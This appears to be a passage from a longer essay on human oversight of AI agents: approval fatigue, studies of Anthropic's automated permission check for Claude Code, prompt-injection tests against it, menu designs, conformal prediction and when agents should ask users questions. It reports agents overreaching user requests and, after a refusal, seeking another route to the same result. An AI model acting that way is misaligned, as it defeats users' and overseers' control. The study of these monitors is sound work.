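Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person must approve many requests, most of them harmless. It grows with the number of requests already reviewed, so an analyst might catch a mistake at the start of her shift and miss an identical one at the end. A break could reduce fatigue, but it wouldn't eliminate automation bias, and it might leave her even less aware of what the agent had done.

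*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses two safeguards for a coding agent to illustrate the problem. The one that asks a person about more actions leads to a worse outcome, though most people would call it safer, because its questions about routine actions use up attention the person needs for the dangerous action. Some users stop reviewing altogether. In 80 of the 290 reports of file trouble, the user's settings approved everything automatically, because the user would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session.

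Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to take a single action. That figure alone doesn't show how well users catch mistakes, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they are clearly willing to refuse some things, although many probably rejected a plan because they preferred another approach, not because they saw a danger.

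Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped it. Auto mode, an automated check that Anthropic offers in place of most approvals, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

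The testers added almost nothing to the automated check because it caught all but six of the commands they caught. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed the same. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous request appeared. Testers who clicked through requests quickly may have reached 50 sooner and been less careful from the start. Fatigue within the session also can't explain why so few testers caught the command early on.

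The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. Developers have more to lose and know better which commands look out of place. But they may also have approved thousands of harmless requests over several months, which could make them even less attentive than the testers. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it wants customers to trust the automated check.

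Its comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, from accounts that allowed this use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions where users approved actions manually and 2.4% of automatically checked sessions. Anthropic didn't randomly assign sessions to manual or automatic checking, so the two groups may have involved different users and tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the software flagged more harmless sessions in one group, that group would look safer than it was.

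### How the automated check works

The check is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the model doesn't receive the agent's comments, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reviews those cases. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

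A check that blocked everything would stop every dangerous command, so the 89% means little without the rate of wrongly blocked actions. The August article doesn't give that rate. It reports that the check blocked something in about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, but not how many of those blocks were mistakes. In tests of an earlier version, Anthropic found that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its employees' work. That version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic wrote that replacing careful manual review with this check was "arguably a regression".

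Outside tests of the check had mixed results. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that the check missed significantly more than 17%, particularly because it didn't monitor file edits. Apollo Research, a safety company that worked with Anthropic, wrote synthetic attacks for a two-week trial, and the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested 720 attempts to hijack the agent through malicious instructions in material it read. None succeeded against three Claude models with the check running, but only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models without it, so the check could make little difference.

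The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant confirmation requests don't keep people safe, but he wants more independent verification of Anthropic's claims. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) notes that the check still missed 11% of the testers' dangerous commands. He also doubts that any such check could stop an attack in which a software package's ordinary-looking instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package. Anthropic has nevertheless extended the check, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the default mode on every plan for people using the agent in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

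Nobody seems to have replicated the tester experiment, but a similar study had a different result. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated check, and some wrote standing rules. Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach and the automated check blocked about 54%, a difference that could be due to chance.

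These participants probably did much better than Anthropic's testers because their task was easier. Everyday actions such as spending money or deleting something are easier to judge than commands, and the participants saw only 18 requests, more than a third of them bad. Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad request among many good ones, which is closer to what an analyst faces.

### Pressure to approve

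A person may notice a problem and approve the request anyway. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns companies not to take repeated approvals as a sign of trust, because they may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. Refusing a request stops the work immediately, while the harm from approving it may never happen or may show up weeks later in someone else's work.

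Refusing a request also doesn't always stop an agent. According to the same study, agents look for another way to reach their goal after a user denies permission, and users can experience this as a severe violation of trust. If the analyst refuses to let the security agent isolate a server, it might ask to block all of the server's traffic at the firewall, which would have the same effect. An analyst who expects more such requests has a reason to give in at the first one. To prevent this, the company could have the software apply a refusal to every action with the same result. Who takes the blame for a bad approval also affects how free she is to refuse, which the section on accountability covers.

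### How good a reviewer has to be

In the earlier calculations, the analyst was always right. Suppose now that she makes mistakes, and that the agent can only isolate the critical server or leave it connected, with no option to restrict its traffic. It proposes isolation and leaves the server connected while she spends ten minutes on her answer, which has an expected cost of $16,000. Without her, mistaken isolation has an expected cost of $120,000 (a 20% chance of losing $600,000). If she approves every correct proposal and catches a share *c* of the mistaken ones, the expected cost of asking her is

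$16,000 + $120,000 × (1 − *c*)

The catch rates in the table come from experiments by Anthropic and by Hossain and colleagues. The participants weren't judging break-ins, so these figures only illustrate how much the catch rate matters.

| Share of mistakes caught | Where the rate comes from | Expected cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests | $130,000 |
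| 14% | Anthropic's testers overall | $119,200 |
| 45% | Volunteers who saw a short description | $82,000 |
| 76% | Volunteers who saw the consequence | $44,800 |
| 100% | A perfect reviewer | $16,000 |

Leaving the server connected has an expected cost of $80,000, so asking her is cheaper only if she catches more than about 47% of the mistaken proposals. If she catches 14%, asking costs $39,200 more than leaving the server connected and only $800 less than letting the agent isolate it immediately. If she catches 5%, asking costs more than immediate isolation too, because the delay costs more than her catches save.

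She may also refuse a share *r* of correct proposals, which would let the intruder complete the attack and add $64,000 × *r* to the expected cost. An analyst who refused everything would catch every mistake, but asking her would cost $80,000, the same as never isolating the server. If *r* is 14%, about the rate at which the volunteers who saw the consequence refused safe requests, she would need to catch 54% of the mistakes instead of 47%.

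A company can measure both rates before it relies on an analyst. It could mix invented proposals, a few of them mistaken, into the real ones and make sure that approving them has no effect. This would take a little of her time, but it would show whether she catches closer to 14% of mistakes or 76%.

### Using a reviewer's attention well

The simplest improvement is to ask the analyst fewer questions. Even a perfect answer about an ordinary server isn't worth a ten-minute wait, so the company should let the agent isolate those servers without asking her. That would also leave her more attention for the critical server. The remaining requests should include what will happen if she says yes and, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends, how easily somebody could reverse it.

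Approving a whole plan at once also reduces the number of questions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* lists the coding agent Devin among the systems that do this. Plans are easier to judge than isolated commands because they show what each step is for, but approving a plan can't cover steps that the agent adds later. If the analyst approves "investigate, then isolate if necessary", she hasn't decided what makes isolation necessary.

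In Yan's study, standing rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but participants who used them blocked less overreach than the other two groups. These participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Only "allow" and "never" save the user's attention, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They then approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, though some may have been happy with an action they hadn't asked for, which Yan would still have counted as overreach.

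Automated checking can take over the repetitive reviews if it has information the agent lacks. Anthropic's check compares each action with the user's instructions, which wouldn't help if the security agent has mistaken maintenance for a break-in. A second model reading the same logs might easily make the same mistake. A simple program that looks up the server in the maintenance schedule would be a better check, and the analyst could then handle the cases where the agent and the schedule disagree. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That is reasonable if these reviews are rare and informative, but Anthropic's own experiment suggests that another prompt in a long series would do little good.

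People can also review the result instead of the steps. At Adobe, according to Anthropic, agents build and verify web pages, and engineers review the finished changes. This works well for code because a change doesn't affect the live site until somebody accepts it, and the reviewer can run tests without relying on the agent's account of its work. But a reviewer who sees only the result can miss harm done along the way. The invoice agent could produce a flawless reconciliation after sending private records to the auditor, so a company would still need to control what leaves its systems.

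For the ordinary servers, the analyst could review the night's isolations together the next morning. She would be too late to prevent an outage, but by then she would know which alerts had been real. If seven isolations were mistaken and nightly backups had triggered five of them, she would see a pattern she might well have missed while approving them one at a time. She could then change the agent's rules before the next night.

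## Offering the user a menu of options

When the security agent asks the analyst to approve isolating the critical server, she can only say yes or no. The agent could instead offer her a choice between isolating the server, restricting its traffic and leaving it connected.

### What counts as a menu

In a menu design, the agent generates and filters the alternatives and the person chooses one, which is roughly level 3 of the ten levels of automation. This differs from a single recommendation awaiting approval, where a person who rejects it has to think of something better herself. A ranked list with a default also shows several options, but it marks one as the agent's preference, which takes effect if she presses Enter or, in some systems, does nothing. With an editable plan, the agent drafts a series of steps, and she can add, remove or reorder them before the agent starts.

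The analyst makes the final decision when she uses a menu, but she is unlikely to choose a response that isn't on it. Restricting traffic on the critical server has an expected cost of $26,000. If the agent omits that response, her best remaining choice is to leave the server connected, at an expected cost of $80,000. The omission raises the company's expected cost by $54,000, even though she chose the best option on the menu.

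Choosing what appears on the menu is therefore a form of autonomy, and a company that limits its agent's actions should also set rules for the menus the agent offers. The company could require every menu to include doing nothing and at least one easily reversible response. It could also have the agent list the responses it ruled out, with a reason for each.

### How suggested routes changed pilots' decisions

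A computer can influence a choice even when people are free to look for other options. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to use a planning program to reroute flights around storms. They randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the program, and every pilot worked through the same four cases.

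In the first version, pilots sketched routes on a map, and the computer calculated the fuel use and arrival time. The second version also let them set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The third had the same tools but suggested a route automatically at the start of each case.

In the first case, all 30 pilots went north around the storm. Nine out of ten in each group with computer-generated routes took the computer's route, compared with two of the ten who could only sketch. Six of the sketchers stayed farther from the storm. Both kinds of route were reasonable. Layton and colleagues think the sketchers differed because they had to choose their route one leg at a time. Deciding whether to turn toward their destination, close to the forecast storm, made them consider what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked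 at a finished route on a national map, saw that it avoided the storm and accepted it.

In the third case, the computer's route was poor. The program treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested flying east between two severe thunderstorms. Of the ten pilots who were shown this suggestion without asking for it, four chose the eastern route, as did three of the ten who could request routes and one of the ten who could only sketch. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

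Nine of the ten pilots who saw the automatic suggestion worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of the sketchers and three of the pilots who could request routes. But several of those who saw the suggestion rejected a western route over one problem, moderate turbulence near its end, and then defaulted to the computer's eastern route without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had chosen.

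Pilots without suggestions made different mistakes. In the second case, four of the ten sketchers flew south around a storm, into headwinds. That route used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer than going north. Three sketchers hadn't looked at the winds. In the third case, one sketcher flew around the entire storm and used 24% more fuel than necessary.

Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer could show the best route of each kind, such as one north of the storm and one south, so that the pilot has to compare them. This would be a real menu, but they didn't test it. They also warn that pilots might fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one, or fail to notice that a route on the list is poor.

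### Building a list that usually contains the right answer

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for building a list that contains the right answer with a chosen probability. It suits problems where past cases have known correct answers, so the security agent could more easily use it to list possible causes of an alert than to list the best responses. For example, the company might want the list to include the true cause 95% of the time.

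1. The company collects alerts with known causes that the agent did not see in training, say 99 of them.
2. For each alert, the agent gives every possible cause a probability. The alert's score is 1 minus the probability of the true cause. If the agent gave maintenance 0.7 and maintenance was the cause, the score is 0.3.
3. The company sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the 95th as the cutoff. In general, with *n* alerts and an acceptable miss rate *α*, the cutoff is score number (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
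4. For a new alert, the agent calculates 1 minus the probability of each cause and lists every cause for which the result is no higher than the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.9, the list includes every cause with a probability of at least 0.1. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.8 to a break-in, 0.15 to maintenance and 0.05 to a nightly backup would list only the break-in and maintenance.

The method works because the score of the new alert's true cause is equally likely to occupy any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, provided the alert comes from the same mix of cases as the other 99. In 95 of those positions, the score is no higher than the cutoff, so the true cause is on the list. If the agent's probabilities are inaccurate, the lists get longer, but the true cause is still missing only about 5% of the time. Lists are also shorter for alerts where the agent is more confident.

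The 95% is an average over all alerts. A company could reach it with lists that always contain the true cause for 90% of its alerts but contain it only half the time for the other 10%. Those 10% might be the actual attacks. The guarantee fails if new alerts differ from the old ones, as they would if an intruder used a new technique.

### Experiments with prediction sets

Researchers call these lists prediction sets. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed requiring experts to choose from the list. This lets the designer control how often the list misleads an expert, who would otherwise have to know when to trust it. Shorter lists make the choice easier but omit the right answer more often, so the method searches for the omission rate that would make the expert most accurate. In simulations of an image-labeling task, accuracy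 rose from about 95% to about 99%. No one actually used the system; the researchers predicted people's choices from the mistakes they had made without it.

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) then tested the idea on 2,751 people, who made 194,407 choices about 1,200 images in 16 categories. People were right 76.0% of the time on their own, and the classifier was right 84.8%. Participants were more accurate when they had to choose from the list than when they could also select "Other" and pick any category, at every competitive miss rate the researchers compared. Presumably, people with the extra option rejected lists that contained the right answer more often than they found the right answer outside the list. Shorter lists also led to better choices when they contained the right answer, except on very easy images.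 The experiment used only one task, which required no specialist knowledge.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in which participants could answer outside the list. The researchers recruited 450 people for three tasks: identifying an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment and deciding what kind of thing a name referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw a model's top three answers and 50 saw a conformal list. The researchers set the conformal lists' miss rate so that both kinds of list were about equally likely to contain the right answer.

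People with conformal lists were more accurate than people with three fixed options on all three tasks. Conformal lists were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers, and their length indicated the model's confidence. Cresswell and colleagues credit both features, but we can't tell from the trial how much each contributed. Conformal lists had no consistent effect on how quickly people answered.

On two of the three tasks, however, the model's first answer was more accurate than people using either kind of list. On the emotion task, the model's first answer was right 67.2% of the time, while people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal lists and 55.4% with three fixed options. People could have done better by accepting the model's first answer, but the researchers deliberately didn't mark it on the list.

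*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) identifies a more basic problem, the lack of a clearly defined best way for a person to use such a list. With a cutoff of 0.9, the analyst would see "break-in or maintenance" whether the agent put the probability of a break-in at 0.15 or 0.8. The action threshold for an ordinary server is 0.17, so she should leave the server connected in the first case and isolate it in the second. A list can remind her to check for maintenance, but she also needs the probabilities to decide whether to isolate the server.

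### When a menu beats a single suggestion

A longer menu is more likely to contain the right option, but the user then has to find it. Suppose that the agent's first suggestion is right 70% of the time and that its three-item menu contains the right option 95% of the time. Let *u* be the share of those menus from which the user picks the right item. If she would otherwise accept every first suggestion, and can't choose anything outside the menu, the menu gives better results when

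0.95 × *u* > 0.70

or *u* is above about 74%. At 60%, the menu lowers her accuracy from 70% to 57%. At 90%, it raises it to about 86%.

The menu has to do even better if she can correct some of the agent's wrong suggestions. If she would notice a third of them and find the right option herself, she would be right 80% of the time without the menu. To match that with the menu, she would need to pick the right item from about 84% of the menus that contain it.

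The figures were similar for the emotion task in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, where the model's top three answers included the right one 94.4% of the time. People needed to pick it in about 71% of those cases to match the accuracy of the model's first answer. They managed at most about 59%.

The calculation leaves out the time spent choosing. If the critical server stays connected while the analyst compares three responses, each extra minute has an expected cost of $1,600. The calculation also gives all mistakes the same weight, although wrongly isolating that server costs 12 times as much as wrongly restricting its traffic. A menu that makes her slightly less accurate could still save money if it helps her avoid the most expensive mistakes.

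### Plans that the user can edit

A menu suits a decision that the user can make in one step. For longer tasks, some agents show a plan that the user can change. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an interface that displays the agent's plan in an editor before the agent starts and then tracks how many steps the agent has completed. Its designers expect three benefits. Users can contribute what they know about how to do the task, they may be better than the agent at planning some kinds of work, and they can watch the agent less closely once they have seen the plan.

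The security agent might plan to restrict the critical server's traffic, copy its logs, isolate it and then check the maintenance schedule. An analyst could prevent a needless outage by moving the schedule check to the beginning. If she could only choose from a menu of finished plans, she might have to reject the whole plan because of one misplaced step.

She can fix a badly placed step more easily than she can notice a missing one. If the plan didn't mention the maintenance schedule, nothing on the screen would remind her of it. The flight-planning experiment suggests this danger is real, because the pilots who built their routes leg by leg thought about the uncertain forecast, while most of those who looked at a finished route did not. Editing a draft falls somewhere between building a plan and reviewing a finished one, since an analyst who changes one step may barely look at the rest.

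*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested agents that plan first and then act. In a simulation, 248 people used the agents for six everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying by credit card. The researchers varied how much users took part in planning and in execution. The agents could work well when the plan was high-quality and users were involved as needed while the agents carried it out. But users could easily misjudge how far to trust an agent when its plan seemed plausible.

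These results cast some doubt on the third benefit that Magentic-UI's designers expect. A good plan might let the user pay less attention later, but she may not be able to tell that it is good, and the agent may still need her help to carry it out. Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of the plans they saw, but that figure doesn't measure whether they rejected the right ones.

Another approach is to keep the user involved throughout the work. *Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for scientific researchers in which the user and the agent plan and carry out steps together in a shared document. Planning and execution alternate, so a researcher can change later steps after seeing the results of earlier ones. This suits a literature review, where reading the first papers often changes the question. It would suit the server case less well, because the intruder could keep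 copying data while the analyst and the agent revised their document.

### When the right option is missing

A compulsory menu guarantees a mistake whenever it omits the right answer. Suppose this happens with five alerts out of 100, and the analyst would have identified the cause of three of them on her own. If the menu also helps her get ten alerts right she would otherwise have got wrong, she gets seven more right overall, but the menu has caused three new mistakes.

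A system that offers a menu of options can lead a person to fail where she would have succeeded without it. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call this counterfactual harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. Their method lets a designer cap the rate of such failures. Using people's choices from two earlier studies, they found a trade-off between average accuracy and counterfactual harm, so a designer may have to give up some accuracy to prevent it.

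A "none of these" option would let users reject the whole menu. In the 2023 experiment with 2,751 people, a similar option made participants less accurate, but they were worse than the classifier at the task, and a mistake about an image did no harm. A security analyst may know about a maintenance job that doesn't appear in any log, and a compulsory menu would stop her from using that knowledge. The menu could also omit the right cause if an intruder used a new technique.

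The company could reasonably make the menu compulsory for routine alerts on ordinary servers, after checking that its analysts do better when they have to choose from it. On the critical server, it should let analysts reject the whole menu, and the agent could restrict traffic while they investigate.

### When the user cannot compare the options

If the user can't tell the options apart, a menu makes her guess. Suppose an agent offers a security analyst three ways to block an intruder, and they differ in technical details she doesn't understand. If all three have the same effect, choosing wastes her time, so the agent should choose. If one of them would also disconnect the payroll system, the agent should make that obvious in the menu.

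Showing the consequences of each option side by side helps, as long as the comparison includes the consequences that matter. The flight-planning program displayed the fuel, time and distance for up to four routes, but not the chance that a storm would move into one of them. For the critical server, the menu could show the probability of a break-in and, for each response, the expected outage, the share of the damage it would prevent and how quickly somebody could reverse it. If the analyst still can't make a better choice than the agent, a single recommendation will at least save time.

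A menu is more useful when the right choice depends on what the user values. In the fourth flight-planning case, going south around a storm used about 2% more fuel than going north and took three minutes longer, but the storm was moving northeast. Ten of the 30 pilots went south. Layton and colleagues point out that there was no objective way to say who was right. Similarly, an analyst and a sales manager might accept the agent's probabilities but disagree about restricting a server's traffic during a holiday sale. The agent can calculate what each response would do, but people at the company have to decide how much turning customers away matters.

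### Defaults that take effect after a set time

If the user may not have time to choose, the agent can add a default to the menu and carry it out when a time limit expires. This combines the menu with the countdown at level 6 of the ten levels, and makes the default as important as the options.

Suppose again that the analyst has a 70% chance of answering correctly after one minute and a 30% chance of being away for half an hour. The agent shows her the menu for the critical server and waits one minute. The table compares three defaults, assuming that she chooses correctly when she returns and that a mistaken restriction or isolation costs the full amount even if she reverses it then.

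| Default if she hasn't answered after one minute | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the server connected | $15,520 |
| Restrict its traffic | $7,384 |
| Isolate it | $37,600 |

Restricting traffic is the best default, even though the agent rates a break-in as the most likely explanation and isolation would be the best response to a break-in. Ranking the responses by how likely each is to be right would put isolation first, but isolation as the default would cost five times as much as restricting traffic. The company should therefore choose the default by expected cost, separately from the ranking.

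The best time limit also depends on how often people respond. With these costs, if the analyst answered fewer than about 13% of the menus within the minute, the agent should restrict traffic immediately and show her the menu afterwards. A company can measure its response rate by recording how many menus expire unanswered.

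## Asking the user for missing knowledge

The agent could ask the analyst for something it doesn't know, such as whether a colleague is doing maintenance on the critical server, and use her answer to choose a response itself instead of having her choose one from a menu.

### Facts, preferences and permission

An agent may lack a fact, a preference or permission. Whether somebody is doing maintenance is a fact, which the analyst may know. But the agent can sometimes find out without her, by checking a calendar or ticket system or by asking another administrator.

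A preference is a choice that somebody at the company has to make, such as whether to turn away customers during a sale to reduce the risk of a leak. Searching can only uncover preferences that people have already expressed, so if nobody has decided, the agent won't find the answer in the company's documents. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop's agent that finds a larger size in stock but still doesn't know whether the customer wants an exchange.

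Permission is even harder to find by searching. An agent can look up permission that somebody has already given, but it can't get new permission that way, because even excellent evidence that the analyst would agree isn't her agreement. Tang and colleagues propose recording verified consent in a ledger, separate from the agent's estimates of what the user wants. The ledger lists what the agent may act on, for what purpose, with which actions and until when. If the ledger doesn't cover an action, the agent may not take it, but it may still ask.

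A careless question can leave it unclear whether the answer reflects the user's knowledge, her preferences, or the limits of her authority. If the agent asks "Should I isolate the server?" and the analyst says no, she may know about maintenance, care more about the sale than the agent assumed, or lack the authority to approve an outage. The agent would respond differently in each case, so it should ask specifically about what it is missing.

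### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the average improvement in a decision from having an answer, before subtracting the cost of asking. To calculate it, compare the best choice now with the best choice after each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is:

value of information = expected cost of the best choice now − Σ *P*(answer) × expected cost of the best choice after that answer

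Take the critical server again, and suppose that the agent can only isolate it or leave it connected. The probability of a break-in is 0.8, and the best choice is to leave the server connected, at an expected cost of $80,000. The agent now asks the analyst whether anybody scheduled maintenance for tonight. Suppose there is a 1 in 6 chance that she says yes, which would lower the probability of a break-in to 0.05, and a 5 in 6 chance that she says no, which would raise it to 0.95. (The weighted average of the two is still 0.8. If the agent expected her answer to raise its estimate on average, it should already have raised it.)

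| Her answer | Chance of this answer | Probability of a break-in | Expected cost of leaving it connected | Expected cost of isolating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1/6 | 0.05 | $5,000 | $570,000 |
| No | 5/6 | 0.95 | $95,000 | $30,000 |

The agent should leave the server connected after a yes and isolate it after a no. Its expected cost is then 1/6 × $5,000 + 5/6 × $30,000, or about $25,800, so the answer is worth about $54,200.

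Waiting for the answer reduces this saving. If the analyst takes five minutes, a real break-in does $10,000 of damage that isolating the server immediately would have prevented. The delay matters only if she says no and there is a break-in, which has a probability of about 0.79, so the expected cost of the wait is about $7,900. (If she says yes, the agent leaves the server connected anyway.) Asking still saves about $46,300, and is worthwhile for any wait up to about 34 minutes.

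On the ordinary server, the same answer is worth only about $2,300, less than a third of the cost of a five-minute wait. The agent knows equally little about the maintenance in both cases, so it can't decide whether to ask based on its uncertainty alone.

An answer is also worth less when the agent already has a fairly safe holding action. If the agent could restrict the critical server's traffic without asking anybody, at an expected cost of $26,000, the analyst's answer would be worth only $7,250.

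An answer is useful only if it can change what the agent does. If a "no" had raised the probability only to 0.85, just below the action threshold of 0.86, the agent would have left the critical server connected whatever she said. But an answer can change the decision without changing the probability. If a manager says that an outage tonight would cost $100,000 instead of $600,000, the threshold falls to 0.5 and the agent should isolate the server. Answers about preferences change the costs in the calculation, while answers about permission change which actions the agent can consider.

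### When to stop searching and ask

The agent could also look for the maintenance record before disturbing the analyst. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this choice for several agents that share one person's attention. Time is divided into equal periods, and in each one an agent can either search its records once or do one unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing information. It can also send the person a question, which stays open until she answers it or the agent finds the answer and withdraws it. She is available in each period with probability *a* and answers at most one question per period.

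The agent doesn't know whether its records contain the answer. Let *r* be the probability that they do, and *s* the chance that a single search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

*q*(*k*) = *rs*(1 − *s*)^*k* / (1 − *r* + *r*(1 − *s*)^*k*)

With *r* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.5, this chance is 30% for the first search, 21% after one failure and 4% after four.

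An agent with no other work left follows two thresholds, both counted in failed searches. One tells it when to ask. The other tells it when to stop searching while its question is open. With an open question and nobody available, another search is worthwhile as long as

*q*(*k*) × (cost of her answering + cost of delay per period / *a*) > cost of a search

The left side is the expected saving from a search. If the search succeeds, the person doesn't have to spend effort answering, and the task avoids an average wait of 1/*a* periods.

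The paper's example assigns a penalty of 1 to each period of delay, 1 to each answer and 0.1 to each search, and assumes the person is available half the time. An agent waiting for an answer stops searching after five failures. When the agent should ask depends on the penalty for notifying the person, which is separate from the effort of answering. It should ask at once if the notification penalty is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8 and after six if it is 60. When this penalty is low, the agent should therefore ask first and search while it waits.

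Wang, Liu and Wang prove that an agent with plenty of other work should sometimes ask sooner than an agent with none, even though it isn't stuck. Suppose that one search shows whether the records contain the answer, that there is a 50% chance they do, and that the notification, the answer and each period of delay each carry a penalty of 1. The other numbers stay the same. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails. An agent with one unit of work left should ask immediately, then work while the person answers, or search if she isn't available. Her answer no longer holds the agent up, whereas searching first would take time away from its work. The chance that she has to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

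In this example, the result holds only if the chance that the records contain the answer is between 0.42 and about 0.53. But when the researchers allowed repeated searches, an extra unit of work raised the best number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined. If the security agent has to copy the server's logs anyway, it should probably ask about maintenance first and copy them while it waits.

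A person helping several agents has to consider their questions together, rather than score each one separately, to decide whom to answer first. Suppose agent A has an urgent task and will probably find its answer in the records, while agent B has a less urgent task and probably won't. If they are the only two, she should answer A. If agent C also needs something that only she knows, she may do better to answer B while A searches, because A will probably find its answer without her, leaving her time to help C.

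The researchers' method for coordinating such questions had an average cost within 0.07% of the best possible in 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. Its average cost was 18 to 31% lower than that of simple rules such as always asking, or searching once and then asking. The researchers also tested it on language-model agents that were choosing suppliers. When searching had a high cost and the person was rarely available, the method reduced the cost by 11.2% compared with a method that ignored the other agents, but this setting included only ten sets of tasks and the savings varied widely. With the same high search cost, it saved nothing when the person was always available.

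In the model, every answer is correct and an agent never acts on a guess. But a security agent has to guess, because if it leaves the server connected while it searches, it is guessing that the delay will do little harm.

### Limiting and pricing questions

Zhang and colleagues tested a blunter approach, the interruption budget, which is a cap on how many optional questions an agent may ask during a task. They also wanted to compare agents that ask equally often but not equally well, so they gave each question a price:

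cost of a question = 1 + reading effort + avoidability

Both surcharges run from 0 to 1, and a language model sets them by rating the question. Reading effort is 1 − readability/20 and avoidability is 1 − value/10, where readability is scored out of 20 and value out of 10. A question gets a high value score only if the answer isn't already in the conversation, the agent's tools can't retrieve it, the task needs it and the user can supply it. "Is anybody working on this server tonight?" might score 18 for readability and 9 for value, giving a total charge of 1.2, including the base of 1. A request for the server's network address, which the agent could look up, might be just as readable but score 1 for value, giving a total of 2.

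The researchers tested eight language models on 382 customer-service tasks involving shops, airlines and telephone companies. Another language model played the customers and revealed details only when the agent asked. The table compares five methods on scales from 0 to 100.

| Method | Task reward | Attention cost | Value of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 49.4 | 29.5 | 63.5 |
| An instruction to ask sparingly | 47.0 | 24.9 | 65.7 |
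| Asking only if the estimated information gain is high enough | 47.4 | 30.7 | 58.6 |
| A budget of one to three questions | 44.7 | 13.7 | 69.4 |
| The same budget, with a review of each question | 43.9 | 12.0 | 71.7 |

In the last method, the agent kept a record of the user's earlier answers and checked each planned question against it. It could then send the question, replace it with a better one or drop it. Reviewing questions without the record lowered both their value and the task reward for the same demand on the user's attention.

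Limiting agents to one question cut the demand on users' attention by 73% and the reward by 7.1 points, while a limit of three cut them by 36% and 2.8 points. Zhang and colleagues report that agents with these limits kept 86 to 94% of the reward, but they acknowledge that this makes the limits look better than they are, because agents that never asked anything already earned much of that reward. The limited agents kept 49% to 80% of the extra reward that came from asking.

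The method that estimated information gain did surprisingly badly. It used slightly more attention than having no limit, and its questions were the least valuable. This was only one version of the idea, but it shows how much the calculation for the critical server depended on knowing in advance how each answer would change the probability. An agent that has to estimate this may get it wrong.

The number of questions a model asks is a poor guide to how much it learns. On the telephone-company tasks with no limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points over never asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Some agents also asked too little. In the shopping tasks, customers withheld about seven requirements each, and even agents with no limit learned only 31% of them. Budgets also helped less on a separate set of research tasks, where they reduced demands on users'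 attention by 15.6% but lowered scores by 3.1 points.

### A robot that asked for help

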